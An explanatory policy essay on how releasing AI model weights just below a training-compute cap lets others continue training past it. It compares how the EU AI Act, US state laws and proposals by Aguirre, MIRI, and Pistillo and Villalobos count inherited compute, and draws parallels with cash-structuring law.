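# Releasing model weights just below a training-compute cap so that others can continue training

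## How a published model could carry training past a compute cap

A training-compute cap is a limit on how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. Researchers, campaigners and a few members of the US Congress have proposed caps to prevent, or at least delay, the development of AI systems too capable for people to control. But a developer could train a model to just below the cap and publish it online, where someone else could download it and continue training. The finished model would have been trained with more computation than the cap allows, even though neither developer exceeded the cap.

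What the rule counts determines whether anyone has broken it and who is liable, for what, and when.

### Weights, training and FLOP

Leading AI models are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The biggest models have trillions of weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is noise. In pre-training, a program runs the model over trillions of word fragments, called tokens. It compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual one and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Post-training starts from the resulting weights and changes them further. It includes fine-tuning, which uses smaller, more carefully chosen sets of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens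 whatever led to good results.

Training has no fixed end point, because the weights are a file and anyone who has the file can train the model further. Further training of either kind is called continued training. A later party that does this is a downstream developer, and the model it starts from is the base model. A model has open weights if its developer has published the file for anyone to download, run and train.

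Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication. FLOP are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. A cap limits that total, so training on slower chips takes longer but uses up just as much of the cap.

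A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25, according to *Key aspects of how modern general AI systems are made*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Aguirre adds that work on this scale would take around a billion years if everyone on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without a break.

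The formula adds up training compute regardless of who owns the machines. If one developer trains a model on 10 trillion tokens and another continues with 10 trillion more, the total is the same as if a single developer had done both. The legal rule therefore has to specify which compute ledger (the running total of FLOP charged against a model or a developer) each operation goes on.

### Why count computation at all

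Most people who want a compute cap would rather limit dangerous abilities directly. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the standard reason for capping compute instead. MIRI, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points out that nobody can know a model's capabilities until after training, when it may be too late to contain them. Developers can estimate compute before they start, and inspectors can check it from outside by monitoring the chips.

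Scaling laws link compute to capability. When developers increase compute along with the number of weights and the amount of data, the model's error in predicting unseen text falls along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve much less smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on an arithmetic test before performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which may be right, although a nearly correct answer in arithmetic is still wrong.

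Training compute is a rough proxy for capability, and it becomes less accurate over time. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year, and suspects that the recent pace is faster. Post-training makes the proxy even less accurate. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that many post-training methods improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase would, while using far less compute.

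There is also no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Published estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run. A cap measured this way would not count any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by a downstream developer. The European Union's AI Act instead counts the cumulative compute of all activities meant to enhance a model before deployment, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

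### Caps, trigger thresholds and who wants them

A cap makes training above a certain figure unlawful. A trigger threshold leaves it lawful and attaches duties to it.

Most compute rules in existing law impose duties once a model passes a threshold. Under the EU Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its provider must then evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it against intruders and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data; President Trump revoked the order. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a 10^26 threshold, but the state's later law, SB 53, uses the same figure and has been in force since January 2026. A 2025 US Senate bill, S. 2938, also uses 10^26, according to a summary by the bill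 tracker Congress Docket.

Caps exist so far only as proposals, and the numbers are far apart:

- Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would ban the development, transfer, possession and use of systems above 10^24 FLOP, with regulation starting at 10^21.
- MIRI's draft agreement also bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and post-training has a separate limit.
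- Aguirre proposes a limit of 10^27 FLOP, with a counting method that includes compute inherited from earlier models.
- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause work on "advanced" AI. The sponsors' summary puts the line at 10^25 operations, as reported by Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

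The American bill would use 10^25 first as a cap and later as a trigger for licensing. Its pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies could then build advanced AI with a charter from the department. They would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department could move the threshold as the technology changed (Wilkins, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

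The bill also uses criteria other than compute. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile reading in a libertarian magazine, points out that the bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research. A model could therefore be far below 10^25 and still be illegal. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include a system that "can easily be modified" to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, this might cover a base model before anyone has continued training it.

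How much anyone gains by getting around the rule depends on whether it is a cap or a trigger. Staying under a trigger saves a developer the cost of tests and reports, while getting around a cap produces a model that nobody may lawfully make.

The usefulness of a new release also depends on the level of the cap. By MIRI's estimates, the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also open, is above 10^25. Under a cap of 10^24, a downstream developer would not need a new release from just below the cap, because many people already have copies of older models trained well above it. MIRI's draft lets people keep using those models. A new release would help mainly if better algorithms had made it stronger than the old ones. Under a cap of 10^27, however, a model published just below it could well be the best starting point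 available to the public.

### One unit, two developers

Suppose the cap is 1 unit of compute. Developer A uses 0.95 units to train a model and publishes the weights. Developer B downloads them and trains the model with another 0.95 units. The model has now received 1.90 units of training, nearly twice the cap.

| What the rule counts | A's ledger | B's ledger | Does anyone exceed the cap? | What if A had done both stages? |
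|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each training run | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | Still no |
| Each developer's own training of the model | 0.95 | 0.95 | No | Yes, A does |
| The model's whole history | 0.95 | 1.90 | Yes, B does, after adding 0.05 | Yes, A does |

A cap that counts compute per run barely limits total training, because developer A can stop at 0.95 times the cap, save the weights, and start a second run the next day without any help from B. Counting per developer prevents this, but B's count still starts from zero when it continues training A's model. B can then publish its own weights, and a third developer can take the model to 2.85 times the cap. After n developers, the total is 0.95 × n times the cap, so it can grow without limit while every developer obeys the law.

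Of the three methods, only counting all the compute used to train the model, including by earlier developers, stops successive developers from carrying it past the cap. Under this method, B starts at 0.95 and can use only 0.05 more. A complies with the cap under all three methods, so a legislator who thinks A did something wrong by publishing will need a rule about A's conduct rather than the amount of compute used.

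MIRI says that 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars and would take 730 days on 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. If the cap is 10^24 FLOP, B can add the missing 0.05 of the cap and cross it for roughly $50,000, or about 37 days on those 16 chips. A small company or a rich hobbyist could do that. If the cap is 10^27, the same 0.05 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the compute used to train GPT-4. At MIRI's price that costs some $50 million, which far fewer people and companies could afford.

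### Handoffs, hopeful releases and innocent ones

The arithmetic is the same whoever A and B are. The appropriate legal response probably isn't.

In a handoff, B is A's affiliate: A owns or controls it, or has it under contract. California's statute on frontier AI developers, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. A rule could add up the ledgers of all affiliates, which would put the pair at 1.90. The Californian definition would reach a subsidiary but not, on its face, an independent contractor, so a drafter worried about handoffs would want to mention contracts as well. A could send B the file without publishing it, but publication gives B an innocent explanation of where the weights came from.

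In a hopeful release, A stops training at 0.95 of the cap and publishes the weights, perhaps with data and code that make it easy to resume. A has no agreement with anyone but expects that someone will continue the training. Adding up compute across affiliates would not catch this, because whoever continues is not A's affiliate. Only A's purpose distinguishes it from a developer that publishes a similar model for other reasons, and any evidence of that purpose would be in A's internal plans and messages.

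A developer A that only wanted to publish a good model might also stop at 0.95 of the cap, because anyone who wants the best lawful model will train close to the limit. Stopping just short of it is therefore very weak evidence of a scheme. B may be innocent too. If A never disclosed its compute, B has to estimate it from the number of weights and a guess at the number of tokens. Under an inherited ledger, which counts A's compute toward B's total, a bad guess could lead B to break the law unintentionally.

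All three scenarios end with the same model file, trained with a total of 1.90 units of compute. People concerned about what that file can do have little reason to care how it was made, but its history is nearly all that matters to someone deciding whom to punish. Much of the disagreement about remedies comes from this difference in concerns.

### What publication changes

If A keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access, it can watch what customers do, refuse some of them and shut the service down. It loses these controls once it publishes the weights. A can delete its download page, but other people keep their copies, and a court order against A does not apply to those copies. A can attach a licence that forbids training past the cap, and can sue the violators it identifies. It will not learn about most of the others, or find out how many FLOP they added, what data they used,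 or whether they trained away its safeguards.

Publication also changes enforcement, because inspectors who had one known developer to watch, probably in a large data centre, now have to watch everyone with enough chips to supply the difference. Under a low cap that is a lot of people, and MIRI concedes that even a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Many downstream developers can also work from the same release at once, each starting with 0.95 units of training they did not have to do themselves, and penalizing one of them leaves the others with their copies.

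A regulator also cannot fully correct a mistake. If it decides two years later that 0.95 was too close to the danger, it can lower the cap for new models, but the old weights will still be in circulation, and downstream developers will have better methods for training them further.

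## The case for counting inherited compute

The most direct response is an inherited ledger, which makes developer B start at 0.95, where developer A stopped.

People want a cap because of what a heavily trained model might be able to do, and that depends on its weights. The effect of the 1.90 units of training on the weights is the same whether one company did all of it or two companies split it, and whether or not the second company knew of the first. Restarting the count at zero for the second company would leave out training that still contributes to what the model can do.

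Counting inherited compute also means that the regulator does not have to prove the developers coordinated. A developer that continues training released weights breaks the cap if the combined compute exceeds it, whether the original developer arranged this, hoped for it or never intended it. The drawback is that the original developer goes unpunished even if it did arrange it.

Adding A's compute to B's assumes that a FLOP from B improves the model about as much as one more FLOP from A would have. If continued training is less efficient than a single long run, the combined total will overstate what B's model can do. Supporters of a cap can probably accept that error, since it is on the cautious side.

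### Aguirre's compute causal graph

Anthony Aguirre, who proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP, has worked out in some detail what such a ledger should contain. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* he defines a "compute causal graph", which is roughly a family tree of computations. An auditor would build it backwards:

1. Take an output of the model, such as its answer to a question.
2. Include every earlier digital computation that could have changed this output if its own result had been different. This brings in the training, the preparation of the training data and the running of the model.
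3. If any of the inputs came from another AI model, do the same for that model, and then for any models behind it.
4. Stop following a branch where a human made a significant change to the input.
5. For the cap, add up only the computations behind the network itself, and leave out the running of it. Aguirre calls this total Training Compute.

In doubtful cases, Aguirre would include a computation unless there is a clear reason to think it made no difference.

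For a single network trained on human writing, the result is the figure that developers usually report. For a fine-tuned model, it is the base model's Training Compute plus the compute used to fine-tune it and to prepare the fine-tuning data. In the two-developer example, that gives 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, plus any compute B used to prepare its data.

The graph goes further than most rules on distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" network to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". Suppose B starts from random weights and spends 0.30 units training a student on the outputs of A's model. B has not used A's weights, but Aguirre would still count the teacher's compute, which puts the student at 1.25 units, over the cap. If B pays for a chatbot to write its training data, the chatbot's training compute would also count.

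Aguirre would not count trials that a human rejected. Suppose B runs ten separate continuations of A's model at 0.04 units each, and an engineer keeps the best one. The model's total would be 0.99, even though B's chips did 0.40 units of work. If a program had picked the best one, all ten runs would count and the total would be 1.35. This distinction is odd for a method designed so that it doesn't matter who did what. The practical reason is presumably that developers run too many failed experiments for anyone to count.

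Aguirre's ban covers both training and deploying models above 10^27 FLOP until an international agreement lifts the cap. So if an anonymous B published a model at 1.90 times the cap, the companies that deployed it would also be breaking the rule, and they are much easier to find than B.

### Counting only large additions

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose a milder version. When they wrote, President Biden's executive order was still in force. It set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward it.

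In their example, a developer has a model below the threshold and wants a better one. Training it from scratch would exceed the threshold and trigger reporting duties, so the developer instead fine-tunes the old model on general-purpose data. The fine-tuning compute is below the threshold by itself but above it when added to the compute from the original training. The total would be the same if a second developer did the fine-tuning.

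Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They regard anything above that as disguised retraining. They consider it impractical to count all fine-tuning, which typically uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024, more than any regulator could track.

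The 15% comes from a scaling law. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest addition that reliably makes a measurable difference. The model's loss, meaning its error in predicting unseen text, varies by about 1% from chance, so they wanted a fall of 2% to be confident that the improvement was real. They used the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, and took loss to fall with compute C as

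loss ∝ C^(−0.15).

If a developer increases compute by a fraction x, a 2% fall in loss means

(1 + x)^(−0.15) = 0.98

1 + x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144.

So x is 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

The arithmetic is right, but the formula omits the floor in the Chinchilla law, a loss of about 1.69 that no amount of compute can remove. The exponent of 0.15 applies only to the loss above that floor. The Chinchilla model has a loss of about 1.94 under the law, so only about 0.25 can shrink. Cutting the total loss by 2% would therefore take roughly three times the compute rather than 14.4% more, which makes 15% much too low by their own test.

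The 15% threshold may be too high, judged by what models can do. Researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o with extra training in step-by-step reasoning. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. Their best guess is that the extra training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although o1 also had more time to think about each question. At that level, a 15% rule would not have counted the extra training, so 15% is best treated as a convenient round number.

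Pistillo and Villalobos also claim that, with their rule, models of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP "would fall within the threshold" of 10^26. This doesn't follow. Adding 15% to such a model brings it to about 1.7 × 10^25, which is nowhere near. For a 15% addition to reach 10^26, the base model has to be at

10^26 / 1.15 ≈ 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

A developer could take a model from 1.5 × 10^25 to 10^26, but would have to add 8.5 × 10^25, almost six times the original training compute. It could also start from 10^24 and add 9.9 × 10^25. The 1.5 × 10^25 figure is 15% of 10^26 and isn't a special threshold. It may come from confusing the size of the addition with the size of the base.

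The slip matters because they use the figure to argue that enforcement would be easy, since fewer than ten developers had trained models that large. But a downstream developer can start from a base model of any size, so the number of developers a regulator has to watch depends on how many can afford the additional training.

### What European law counts

The EU's AI Act comes closest to counting inherited compute, though for a threshold that triggers obligations and not a cap. The cumulative count comes from recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, which covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment" without specifying who carries them out.

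B probably can't exclude its own training from the count by arguing that the model was deployed on the day A published it. Recital 97 says that developers can fine-tune models "into new models", and B's new model has its own deployment, which comes after B's training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are more specific. Annex A.1, which the main text cites as paragraphs 115 and 116, says that as a general rule providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If they built the model by "integrating pre-existing model weights, for example through weight initialisation", they should include the compute used to train those weights. Continued training begins by initialising a network with someone else's weights, so this seems to describe B exactly.

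B probably has to add A's compute even if A's model was below 10^25 FLOP, although the guidelines never discuss this case directly. Their section on modified models with systemic risk covers only base models that were already classified as having systemic risk. But B's model can also qualify in the ordinary way, if its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. If A and B each used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the total for B's model is 1.9 × 10^25 and B should notify the Commission.

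The Commission normally treats a downstream developer as the provider of the modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original compute, so B could continue training A's model to almost 1.27 times the threshold without anyone owing the extra duties.

The Commission treats later development "by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's lifecycle. If A hands a model to B to continue training on A's behalf, B's compute counts toward A's total, and the one-third test does not apply.

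Unlike Aguirre's rules, the Commission's rules for distillation let providers leave out the compute that trained the teacher model. Providers can also leave out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to tell such data apart from other public data. This second exclusion solves a problem for Aguirre. A lot of text on the web now comes from chatbots, so an auditor who followed every branch of the causal graph would have to add to almost any new model's total the training compute of every chatbot whose writing it had learned from.

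For a threshold of 1 unit and a base model at 0.95, the three methods give these totals:

| What B does | Aguirre | 15% rule | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues A's training with 0.95 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Continues A's training with 0.10 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.05, but B is not a provider |
| Trains a new student with 0.30 on A's outputs | 1.25 | Does not apply | 0.30, plus the cost of generating the outputs if B keeps them private |

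The guidelines are only the European Commission's interpretation. The Commission notes that they are not binding and that the Court of Justice has final authority. But the Commission enforces the rules and has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

### What American state laws count

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws with almost the same definition of a "frontier model". California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a broadly trained general model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The count includes "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* also interprets the California and New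 York thresholds as covering the original run plus later training.

If A spends 9.5 × 10^25 operations training a model and B spends the same amount continuing to train it, then on the natural reading B's model is a frontier model, with a total of 1.9 × 10^26. A's compute counts because "the original training run" is not limited to the developer's own.

But the duties fall on a "frontier developer", which SB 53 defines differently, as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use, at least as much computing power" as the threshold requires. A and B each used only 9.5 × 10^25, so the frontier model has no frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report about it. The legislature seems to have had heavy users of compute in mind. An analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's hearing on *SB 53* (2025) describes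 the targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power".

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026, uses the same two definitions, so compute from an unrelated developer counts toward the model but not toward B. But it defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If A and B planned a handoff together, New York could treat them as a single person who used 1.9 × 10^26 operations. This would not cover a release in which A only hoped that someone would continue training. SB 53's definitions include no such provision for groups.

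Of the three, Illinois comes closest to counting inherited compute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (originally SB 315) defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the model definition. Those specifications include the original run, so a regulator could argue that B qualifies. B would reply that it can't have trained "using" computing power that A had already used. Both readings seem possible, and a court may have to choose. Illinois shares New York's definition of a person.

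All three laws mention affiliates only to add up revenue when deciding whether a developer is large. They do not add up the affiliates' compute.

According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, but the amendment dropped this rule. Even the original Act would not have covered a model distilled from A's model, because A's model is at 0.95 of the threshold and so is not a frontier model.

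A legislature could easily close these gaps in the wording of the law by defining the developer as anyone who trains a model past the threshold, counting compute that other people used on it. California has an occasion to do this, because SB 53 requires its Department of Technology to recommend any changes to these definitions by January 2027. All three laws only impose duties on developers, so under the current wording the public mostly just misses some reports, but the same wording in a cap would let two unrelated developers together build a model that the cap forbids.

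### When nobody knows the history

To count inherited compute, B needs to know how much compute was used to train the released model, and it may have only an estimate. If B's guess at the number of training tokens is off by a factor of two, its estimate of the inherited compute will be too.

Much smaller errors matter near a cap. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% error margin, so a model that A honestly reports at 0.95 of the cap might be anywhere from about 0.67 to 1.24. B's remaining 0.05 is well within that margin.

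The best reply is to make A responsible for the number. A cap could require anyone who publishes a large model to publish its training compute, let downstream developers rely on that figure, and penalize A if it lied. B would then start from the published 0.95 even if the true figure was different. European law doesn't do this at present. It normally requires providers to document the computational resources they used, but it exempts many open models below the systemic-risk threshold, which are the models whose compute B would need to know.

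For older and anonymous models, a regulator could follow Aguirre's approach to doubtful cases and assume the worst. This is less harsh than it sounds, because a model's size limits how much compute it can plausibly have absorbed. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, a model with a billion weights would reach the limit only after training on about 170,000 trillion tokens. One small model in the Commission's examples was trained on 36 trillion, which is already a lot. Small models could therefore pass without any records, and the presumption would apply only to large ones, which are far fewer.

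A dishonest B is harder to deal with, because it could take A's weights, train them past the cap, and claim to have trained from scratch with 0.95 units of its own compute.

Comparing the two models' weights may reveal that B continued training from A's weights. Training from scratch starts from random numbers, so two independently trained models end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and learned from the same text. Continued training starts from A's weights and shifts them, so an inspector can check whether the weights in matching layers are more similar than they would be by chance. B can disguise the resemblance by shuffling the order of the neurons, the units within each layer, without changing the model's behaviour. The inspector can respond by pairing up the most similar neurons first, or by comparing quantities that shuffling does not affect.

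Open weights help here because the inspector can always get A's public file for comparison. B's file is harder to get if B only sells access through a website, so the inspector would need a legal power to demand it.

The test also gets weaker as B does more training. A model that has had as much training from B as from A has moved further from its parent than a light fine-tune, which stays very close. Regulators would care most about these heavily trained models, so someone would need to establish the test's error rate on them before a court relied on the result. B could also add layers or retrain some of them from random values. If B distils A's model into a new network, the two share no weights to detect.

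A positive result would identify the parent model but would not show how much training B had added. This hardly matters when the parent is near the cap. If B started from a model at 0.95, it has to show that it added no more than 0.05, which will be hard for a company that has just lied about starting from scratch.

### Merged models and small additions

Developers often make a new model by averaging the weights of two existing ones, which takes almost no compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train both original models counts toward the merged model's total.

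Models that merge well usually have a common ancestor, whose compute should be counted only once. Suppose two people each fine-tune A's 0.95-unit model with another 0.04 units, and a third averages the results. Adding the two parents' totals of 0.99 would give 1.98, which counts A's 0.95 twice. Aguirre's graph is a set of computations, so each one appears only once, and the merged model's total is 0.95 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 1.03.

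This is still over the cap, so the third person has created an unlawful model just by averaging two lawful ones, perhaps on a laptop. A strict supporter of inherited ledgers can accept this on the grounds that the merged weights do draw on 1.03 units of training, but it would be strange to prosecute someone for it.

Small fine-tuners have the same problem. A hospital that adapts A's model to medical notes could push it over the cap without intending to. This should be rare, because typical fine-tuning adds less than 1% of A's compute, and a model at 0.95 of the cap would need more than 5% to reach it. Adding 1% would push a model over only if it was already above 0.99 of the cap.

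A minimum amount, below which new training doesn't count, would deal with most of the remaining cases, though it would let some models slightly exceed the cap. With Pistillo and Villalobos's 15%, B could take A's model to about 1.09 times the cap without any of the new training counting. Under a cap of 10^27 FLOP, that allowance would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, or seven times the compute of GPT-4, which seems far too generous to a small fine-tuner. With a minimum of 1%, B could not take A's model past 0.96 times the cap without the training counting, and most ordinary fine-tuning would still be exempt.

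Whatever the minimum is, it has to apply to the total compute that everyone has added since the original training. If each developer could add just under 15% to the model it received, five in a row could take A's model from 0.95 to 1.91. Counting the total prevents this, but it also means the fifth developer can break the law because of what the first four did. To make this fair to the fifth, each of the first four would have to publish its weights together with the amount of compute it added.

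## The case for starting from zero unless the release was planned as avoidance

Under an inherited ledger, B can break the law because of training that strangers did years earlier. A fresh ledger counts only each developer's own computation, so B starts at zero. A's 0.95 units count against B only if the two were really working together, or if A published the model to get around the cap.

Starting B's count from zero makes inspection easier. B's chips, electricity bills and cloud invoices are good evidence of how much training B did, and an inspector can check them without knowing anything about A.

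### Why free resources might not count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the most developed version of this case. It proposes that a developer count the compute behind everything it does, buys or gets through a partnership, but not the compute behind open models and datasets that it gets free from others.

They are strict about the developer's own work, including preparing data, training teacher models and running experiments it later discards. If B runs ten continuations of A's model at 0.04 units each and keeps one, B's ledger records 0.40 units. In this respect a fresh ledger is stricter than Aguirre's causal graph, which leaves out trials that a human rejected.

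Casper and colleagues give two reasons for the exemption. One is that records of where open models and datasets came from are so patchy that developers often couldn't find out how much compute went into them. This reason is weaker if the law requires A to publish its compute figure, but it still holds for older models.

The other reason is that anyone can download open resources, so their capabilities are a "zero-effort floor." If B adds 0.05 units to A's model, B has added 0.05 units' worth of capability to the world, because the rest was already available.

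### The floor under a trigger and under a cap

The floor argument works fairly well for a trigger threshold, the kind of rule Casper and colleagues mostly had in mind. A regulator with a small staff wants reports from the developers who add the most to what people can already do. B, with its 0.05, isn't one of them, and a regulator that misses B loses only a report.

Under a prohibition, the argument is a good reason not to punish people for using A's model, which is lawful and available to everyone. But it is not a reason to let B train the model to 1.90. A model at 1.90 is not part of the floor until somebody makes and publishes one. Once B has done so, a third developer could use the same argument to start from B's model. The exemption is supposed to reflect how high the floor already is, but under a cap it would also let people raise it.

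The exemption is easier to defend if the cap is low. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), estimates that developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. If the cap were set at that level and all inherited compute counted towards it, nobody could train these models further, and even a hospital's small fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B would be illegal. Anyone can already build on the published models, and nobody released them to get round a cap that didn't exist yet. A legislature could exempt models published before the cap, limit how much compute anyone may add to them, and count the compute behind later releases in full.

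California's vetoed SB 1047 had a secondary threshold for further development of a model that was already above the main one. Casper and colleagues mention this option without recommending it. It would not help with A's model, which is at 0.95 and so below the main threshold.

### Six months and a partnership

The exemption has an obvious loophole, which Casper and colleagues point out. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again, and continue training without counting the compute already used. They suggest that regulators might apply a look-back period and still count anything the same developer openly released shortly before it began the new model, for example within six months. Their definition of development includes curating data, so A can't spend those six months preparing the next dataset and then claim that development has only just begun.

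Their other safeguard is to let the definition of "developer" include several legal entities in formal partnership. This would stop companies from using open-weight checkpoints to divide a project between them, "so long as they had a contractual agreement to do so".

With a cap of 1 unit and 0.95 units of training at each stage, the two safeguards work out like this:

| Who continues A's model | Which safeguard applies | Compute counted |
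|---|---|---|
| A, starting three months after the release | Look-back | 1.90 |
| A, starting nine months after the release | Neither | 0.95 |
| B, under a contract with A | Joint developer | 1.90 |
| B, after a private understanding with A | Neither | 0.95 |
| B, a stranger of the kind A was hoping for | Neither | 0.95 |
| B, a stranger, after an innocent release | Neither | 0.95 |

This rule is meant to restart the compute count at zero when a developer releases weights with no intention of avoiding the cap. The count also restarts when a developer releases weights merely hoping that others will continue training, and when the parties arrange a handoff but avoid signing anything.

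Six months is also rather short for a cap. At the threefold yearly fall in compute requirements that MIRI cites, someone could match A's model from scratch after six months with about

0.95 / √3 ≈ 0.55 units.

If A waits that long and then adds another 0.95, the result is equivalent to a 1.50-unit model by the standards of the day, still well over the cap. After two years the old model is worth only 0.95 / 9 ≈ 0.11 units, so A gains little by waiting. This calculation assumes that the trend continues and that new methods work on old weights, but it suggests that a look-back for a cap should last about two years.

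The partnership rule also needs to be wider. If A owns B, the two may have no contract about the model and no partnership in the ordinary sense. A common-control test, like the one in California's definition of an affiliate, would cover them. The evidence is easy to get, since share registers and board appointments show who controls whom, and the regulator doesn't have to prove intent. But A might own 20% of B, or an investor might hold minority stakes in both and pay for B's chips. Neither arrangement would normally amount to control, so the rule should also cover companies that train with A's money.

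### Training on someone else's behalf

The European Commission's rule about later training by a provider or on its behalf has a similar effect. The rule applies before and after the model goes on the market, and it has no time limit. If A waited nine months or nine years, its new training would still be added to the old total.

"On behalf of" also sounds broader than a contractual partnership. The guidelines don't define the phrase, but it would presumably cover a subsidiary or a contractor, and perhaps someone acting on an informal request.

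The European Commission would decide case by case whether the original provider or someone else has modified a model, and it suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor. Its example is fine-tuning through an API, where the customer chooses the data but the provider keeps the weights. This factor is misleading for open weights, because B completely controls its own copy and so looks independent even if A planned the further training. An investigator would learn more by asking who paid for the training, who chose the data and who got the finished model.

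The guidelines also cover consortia. If a consortium has several organisations develop a model for it and puts the model on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator and sometimes the consortium itself. This rule would suit a project whose members take turns training a model, because the regulator could hold one party responsible. But it depends on somebody having commissioned the work, and strangers who download each other's models have no coordinator. Casper and colleagues leave crowdsourced training to more detailed standards.

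### Splitting up cash

Other areas of law have dealt for decades with people who split a regulated act into lawful pieces. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and since 1986 it has been illegal to split up a transaction to evade the report, a practice called structuring. The regulation, quoted in FFIEC's *Appendix G* (part of a manual for US bank examiners), covers a person "acting alone, or in conjunction with, or on behalf of, other persons", on any number of days and at any number of banks.

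The U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) concerned what prosecutors had to prove. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack. He returned with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report it. So he went to local banks in a limousine the casino provided and bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each one.

Ratzlaf admitted doing this to avoid the reports, and a jury convicted him. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. The criminal penalty applied only to people who "willfully" violated the ban, and Justice Ginsburg took this to mean that prosecutors had to prove Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. She pointed out that people can have fairly harmless reasons for it. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might worry that a bank's report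 would attract burglars. Justice Blackmun, dissenting, thought that anyone who splits up payments to avoid a report already knows that the law regulates such payments, and can't complain of a lack of warning.

After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators generally hadn't collected evidence that defendants knew structuring was illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*. Congress removed the knowledge requirement within the year, and since then a purpose of evading the report has been enough. A similar offence for model weights should probably require a purpose of evasion and leave out the word "willfully".

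Proving purpose is still hard, because the easiest evidence to get is a pattern of amounts. FFIEC warns examiners to look at a customer's history before assuming that deposits of $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday are structuring.

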